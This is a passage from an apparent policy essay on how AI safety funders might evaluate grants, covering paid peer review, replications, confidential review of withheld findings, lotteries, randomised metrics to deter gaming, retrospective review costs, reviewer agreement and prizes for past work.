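Funders should also let grantees check assessments of their work, as the Leiden Manifesto recommends. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought that an idea in a MIRI paper had not previously appeared in peer-reviewed work, but Soares pointed to a 2014 conference paper. He also accepted many of the other criticisms, which made his corrections more credible.

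Replying takes time, and MIRI's senior staff spent so much time on the review that Open Philanthropy counted this as one reason for the $500,000 grant. A grantee can also use a right of reply to get criticism softened. The Alignment Journal will let authors withdraw an accepted paper if they can't agree with the reviewers about the published summary, so the harshest summaries may never appear. A funder could avoid softening its criticism by correcting errors of fact and publishing any remaining disagreement beside the assessment. This rule is an inference from the two cases.

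### Credit for replications, reviews, tools and failures

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that if a funder rewards only visible work, people will neglect other useful work. DORA advises funders to encourage reports of negative results. The Alignment Journal also wants more of them, including impossibility theorems, refutations of published results, and failed attempts to formalise an idea, when the reason for the failure is clear.

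With AI, somebody could produce a hundred failed ideas in an afternoon. A funder could limit credit for failures to attempts the grantee had described in the original application, when there was still a good reason to think they might work. The funder already holds the applications, so checking them would take almost no extra work. The rule is an inference from the general problem of easily produced outputs, and it would miss useful failures from attempts that nobody had planned.

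Reviewing is easier to reward because a funder can pay for it directly. The Alignment Journal tried this at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, offering $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. It paid an average of $300 per review and a total of about $850 per paper, including $100 for a reviewer to write a summary. For its own papers, the journal expects to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000. Under one possible schedule, a reviewer of a 20-page paper would earn $600 for an ordinary review delivered a week early, or $1,500 for an excellent review delivered two weeks early and a summary.

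The journal recognises that paying reviewers could go wrong in several ways. Payment by the page gives editors on a budget a reason to prefer short papers. Editors may reward their friends, and reviewers may suspect that they earn more for praise. The journal plans to adjust or drop the payments if they have bad effects.

Replications need more money. The journal estimates that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. If repeating the main experiment costs a tenth of that, a funder could commission ten replications for the cost of one paper. The funder should choose the experiments, because researchers who choose their own will prefer easy ones, or a friend's results that they expect to confirm.

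### Work that nobody can publish

A researcher who withholds a dangerous finding gets no citations for it, and the Alignment Journal can't review the work because it requires a public preprint. Safety funders could borrow the REF's arrangement for confidential reports. Two or three readers would sign a confidentiality agreement, read the work on a secure system and give the funder a verdict. The funder would publish only a short statement that the work exists and that independent readers thought it sound.

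This would need legal advice, secure storage and readers who work for neither the grantee nor a rival. It would also tempt people to call weak work too dangerous to publish. The readers could therefore judge separately whether the work is good and whether secrecy is necessary, and the grantee could publish whatever is safe. Open Philanthropy had no such arrangement for MIRI's confidential result, and the outside review that changed its mind came a year later. It is an inference that the REF's procedure would work for safety research, and secrets may be harder to keep in a field where most people know each other.

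### Narrative CVs and lotteries

A narrative CV would suit a researcher whose best work is a software library or a forum post. It should be short, perhaps three contributions, each with a link and a named user, because AI can easily pad a longer one. A panel could check one claim per finalist in an afternoon.

Lotteries are harder to recommend. They suit open calls with many similar applications, but Coefficient Giving now intends to find more of its AI governance grants itself. A few projects may also be worth far more than the rest, in which case reviewers who are only slightly better than chance can outperform a lottery. Suppose a fund can support five of ten borderline projects, nine of which are worth 1 and one of which is worth 9. A lottery gives the best project a 50% chance of funding and produces an average total of 9. If reviewers have a 60% chance of including it in their top five,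 the average total is 9.8, or nearly 9% more.

MATS's co-director has argued against randomising admission to the programme because mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, and because even slightly weaker fellows could waste the time of people who have only a few years to reduce the danger. This is a good reason not to draw lots among all strong applicants, but a weaker objection to drawing lots between two applicants whom the mentors rate equally. In that case, MATS would lose little and learn something about its own effect. A funder that drew lots would still have to screen out projects that might do harm, and limit each group to one application.

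### Secret, random and retrospective metrics

Before adopting any measure, a funder can imagine how people would cheat and change the measure accordingly, which Manheim calls "pre-gaming". This takes an afternoon and has no obvious drawback. Manheim also discusses three designs that make cheating harder by keeping people uncertain, but all three conflict with openness.

With a secret metric, the funder explains its goal but not how it will measure success. Manheim warns that such metrics become less effective as people see who gets rewarded, so they work best when a funder uses each one once and then replaces it. In a field this small, a secret metric might not last even one round. The grantmakers' friends would probably learn it first, which would make using it less fair than using a published metric that everyone can game.

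Choosing the measure at random is more promising. Suppose that faking any one of four measures costs a grantee $3,000 of effort, and that a good score is worth $10,000. A grantee who knows which measure the funder will use can make $7,000 by cheating. If the funder picks one of the four at random afterwards, faking a single measure succeeds a quarter of the time, so it brings in $2,500 on average, for a loss of $500. Faking all four costs $12,000, which is also a loss. But an honest grantee who does well on three measures may lose because the funder drew the fourth, and Manheim acknowledges that people may see this as unfair.

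A funder can also choose the metric after the work is finished, once it can see which measures people have manipulated. But it may choose whichever metric favours the groups it already likes. Manheim suggests limiting this choice to dropping or reweighting items on a list fixed in advance, and letting an uninvolved third party decide. Even with these limits, grantees would learn very late which measures counted.

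DORA's advice to publish criteria rules out the secret metric but allows a random draw. A funder could publish its criteria, the list of possible checks and the method of drawing, so grantees would know the rules but not which output a reviewer would open. This combination is an inference from Manheim and DORA, and is the reason for drawing one of each grantee's three outputs at random.

### Outsiders who review finished work

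Outsiders have already reviewed some safety grants after the money was spent. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched the web for evidence of what 23 grants had achieved at least two years later.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as good as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
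| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

The fund's true success rate could be from 48%, if the six grants with unknown outcomes all failed, to 74%, if they all succeeded. When Sempere followed up on some of the grantees who were hard to find online, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or obscure. A funder could avoid most of this uncertainty by asking grantees for a list of their work.

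Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. That was honest, but it left nearly a fifth of the money unexamined. Sempere also kept most of the individual verdicts private, fearing that a mistaken verdict could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk.

The Unjournal, a nonprofit founded in 2023, chooses research, mostly outside AI, that could affect important decisions and pays experts about $50 an hour to review it. They rate the work and say what level of journal it deserves. The Unjournal then publishes the reviews and ratings with any reply from the authors. It has completed more than 55 of these evaluations.

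One review covered a water treatment study that no journal had published, but that had strongly influenced GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in supporting over $145 million of grants. The reviewers found substantial problems and the authors revised the study. According to the Unjournal, GiveWell found this useful and became more confident in water treatment. The Unjournal is seeking donations, but sceptics can check its account with GiveWell. The case also shows that a funder doesn't have to wait for a journal to review a study.

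Forum users have tried a cheaper version. *Review AI Alignment posts* invited them to review the best posts of 2021 from a list of 88 nominations. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, doubted that reviewers would notice errors that the authors had missed. Someone replied that reviewers needn't be better than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. Shah accepted this but still didn't expect it to work. Shah also estimated that a public review takes perhaps ten times as much effort as private feedback, because strangers have to be able to understand it.

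### A review of 60 grants

Suppose a funder wants to review 60 past grants totaling $30 million, or $500,000 each on average. Two reviewers each spend two hours on every output, and the funder pays them $150 an hour.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 60 grants × 3 | 180 |
| Reviews | 180 outputs × 2 reviewers | 360 |
| Time | 360 reviews × 2 hours | 720 hours |
| Fees | 720 hours × $150 | $108,000 |
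| Share of the money | $108,000 / $30 million | 0.36% |

Each review costs $300, which is also the average at ODYSSEY. At the Unjournal's rate, the fees would total only $36,000, but fewer specialists might agree to take part. The table leaves out the time of grantees and a coordinator. If the grantees' preparation, at five hours each, is worth $45,000 in total and a coordinator costs $50,000, the full cost rises to $203,000, or about 0.7%. The funder would recover that amount if the review prevented one worthless renewal of average size.

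The same design would be too expensive for small grants. It costs $1,800 per grant in fees, which is about 5% of the average grant Sempere examined (about $35,000). A fund making grants of that size could review one output per grant, or review only a random sample of its grants.

Two hours is enough to read most papers carefully, but not to check a long proof or repeat an experiment. The funder could spend another $30,000 on 20 hours of closer checking for each of ten outputs that seem important or that reviewers disagree about. It should publish its overall findings and keep most of the reviews private. If Shah's estimate is right, writing all 360 reviews for the public would cost more than $1 million.

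#### Do the reviewers agree?

Reviewers should submit their scores before they talk, because discussion produced misleading agreement in the mock NIH panels. Suppose each reviewer says whether an output is a strong contribution, and the results look like this:

| | Second reviewer: strong | Second reviewer: not strong |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: strong | 36 | 24 |
| First reviewer: not strong | 24 | 96 |

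The reviewers agreed on 132 of the 180 outputs, or 73%. But each called a third of the outputs strong, and two people who did that at random would agree on 100. The reviewers therefore reached 32 of the 80 possible agreements beyond chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.40. If we treat kappa as the reliability of a single review, the average of two reviews has a reliability of 0.57.

That is too low for a confident verdict on one output, but the funder can still learn about groups of grants. Suppose it compares 30 grants to individuals with 30 to organisations, and the grants' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 on a five-point scale. The difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so the funder could detect a gap of half a point. A third review of the 48 outputs on which the reviewers disagree would cost $14,400.

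If agreement is close to zero, the funder should find out why before using the scores. The reviewers may have interpreted the criteria differently, in which case a trial on ten outputs would have revealed the problem for $6,000.

#### Conflicts of interest

Nobody should review work by a recent co-author, a colleague, someone they mentored or a direct competitor for the same grant. The grantmaker who originally chose the project should not review it either. These rules are hard to follow in a small specialism. If only five people understand a topic and each has a 40% chance of a conflict, there is a 9% chance that fewer than two are free to review. That would affect about five of the 60 grants.

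Leaving those five out, as Sempere did, would exempt the grants where favouritism is most likely. The funder could instead pair one specialist with a capable outsider, such as a mathematician from another field. Open Philanthropy used outside academics, although it found only one for the most technical of MIRI's papers. The Alignment Journal is experimenting with language models to find reviewers outside the usual group, which may help. If both specialists have a conflict of interest, the funder can use one of them, disclose the conflict publicly and check whether that reviewer's scores are unusually high.

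Reviewers may also want money from the funder whose grants they are judging. An outside coordinator could run the review and keep the reviewers' names from both the funder and the grantees. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) is a precedent for publishing reviews without names, though in a small field researchers can sometimes guess who reviewed their work. The journal plans to let a member of its advisory board hear complaints against editors, and a funder could appoint someone to a similar role.

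#### Would counting papers have worked?

The funder should hide paper and citation counts from the reviewers, who might otherwise base their scores on them. Once the reviewers have scored the grants, the funder can split the grants at the median on both measures.

| | Higher rating | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|
| More papers | 18 | 12 |
| Fewer papers | 12 | 18 |

In this hypothetical result, a funder that had picked the 30 grants with the most papers would have missed 12 of the 30 that reviewers rated highest. Paper counts and ratings seem weakly related, but 60 grants are too few to be sure, because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five even if there were no relationship.

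The funder could learn more by looking at the 24 grants where the two measures disagree. If the 12 with high ratings and few papers mostly produced software or confidential work, the funder would know what a paper count leaves out. If they mostly went to people the reviewers knew, it would have a reason to distrust the ratings. Even a strong relationship between the two measures wouldn't justify basing future funding on paper counts, since making the count a target would make it a worse measure (Goodhart's law).

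Manheim recommends using some measurements only as feedback, with no reward attached. In the first round, the funder could use the ratings to examine its own decisions and promise not to cut anyone's funding because of them. Grantees would then have less reason to game the review. But a funder that learned a project was worthless would find that hard to ignore at renewal, so it should promise only what it can keep.

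### Paying after the results

A funder that can recognise good work once it is done could also pay for it then, instead of having to predict which proposals will succeed. Sempere observed that grantees with experience of the work they proposed seemed to do much better, which suggested a model in which people first work unpaid to show what they can do and get paid later. Sempere added that this model has drawbacks. The most obvious is that only people with savings or another job can afford to start.

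Existing examples are mostly small or partial. The Unjournal offered $500 for the most valuable independent evaluation of research, and the Alignment Journal is considering awards such as a paper of the year. Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI partly rewarded past work, since the funder's advisers agreed that MIRI deserved some support for explaining early on why it might be hard to give AI the right goals. MIRI itself wanted to put $5 million into prizes for solving open technical questions. A prize suits a question with a definite answer, such as whether a theorem is true, because judges have little room for favouritism.

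Development impact bonds go further by having investors pay for a project and a funder repay them if it achieves an agreed result. According to Manheim, the result has to represent a real improvement, be measurable, resist manipulation and be attributable to the project. A vaccination programme might meet all four conditions, but the result of a project to prevent an AI catastrophe can't be measured. Repayment would have to depend on a substitute such as a benchmark score, which would have all the problems of a target.

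Retrospective payment could also make researchers more cautious. If a project costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of success, the prize must be $500,000 for researchers to break even on average, and nine out of ten who try will get nothing. Most would choose something safer, which would worsen the bias some people in the field already complain about towards tractable problems. Judges also make mistakes, so a researcher who succeeds could still lose $50,000 if the panel is unsympathetic.

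Safety funders could keep paying salaries in advance and reserve a small part of the budget for awards to work that turns out to be valuable. A tenth of the $30 million would fund 30 awards of $100,000, and candidates could come from the review of finished grants. To limit lobbying, the funder could also consider work that nobody had nominated, including work it had refused to fund. The awards would therefore give the funder a reason to look at its rejected applications, which a review of its own grants would not cover. This proposal is an inference from Sempere's observation and the examples of prizes.
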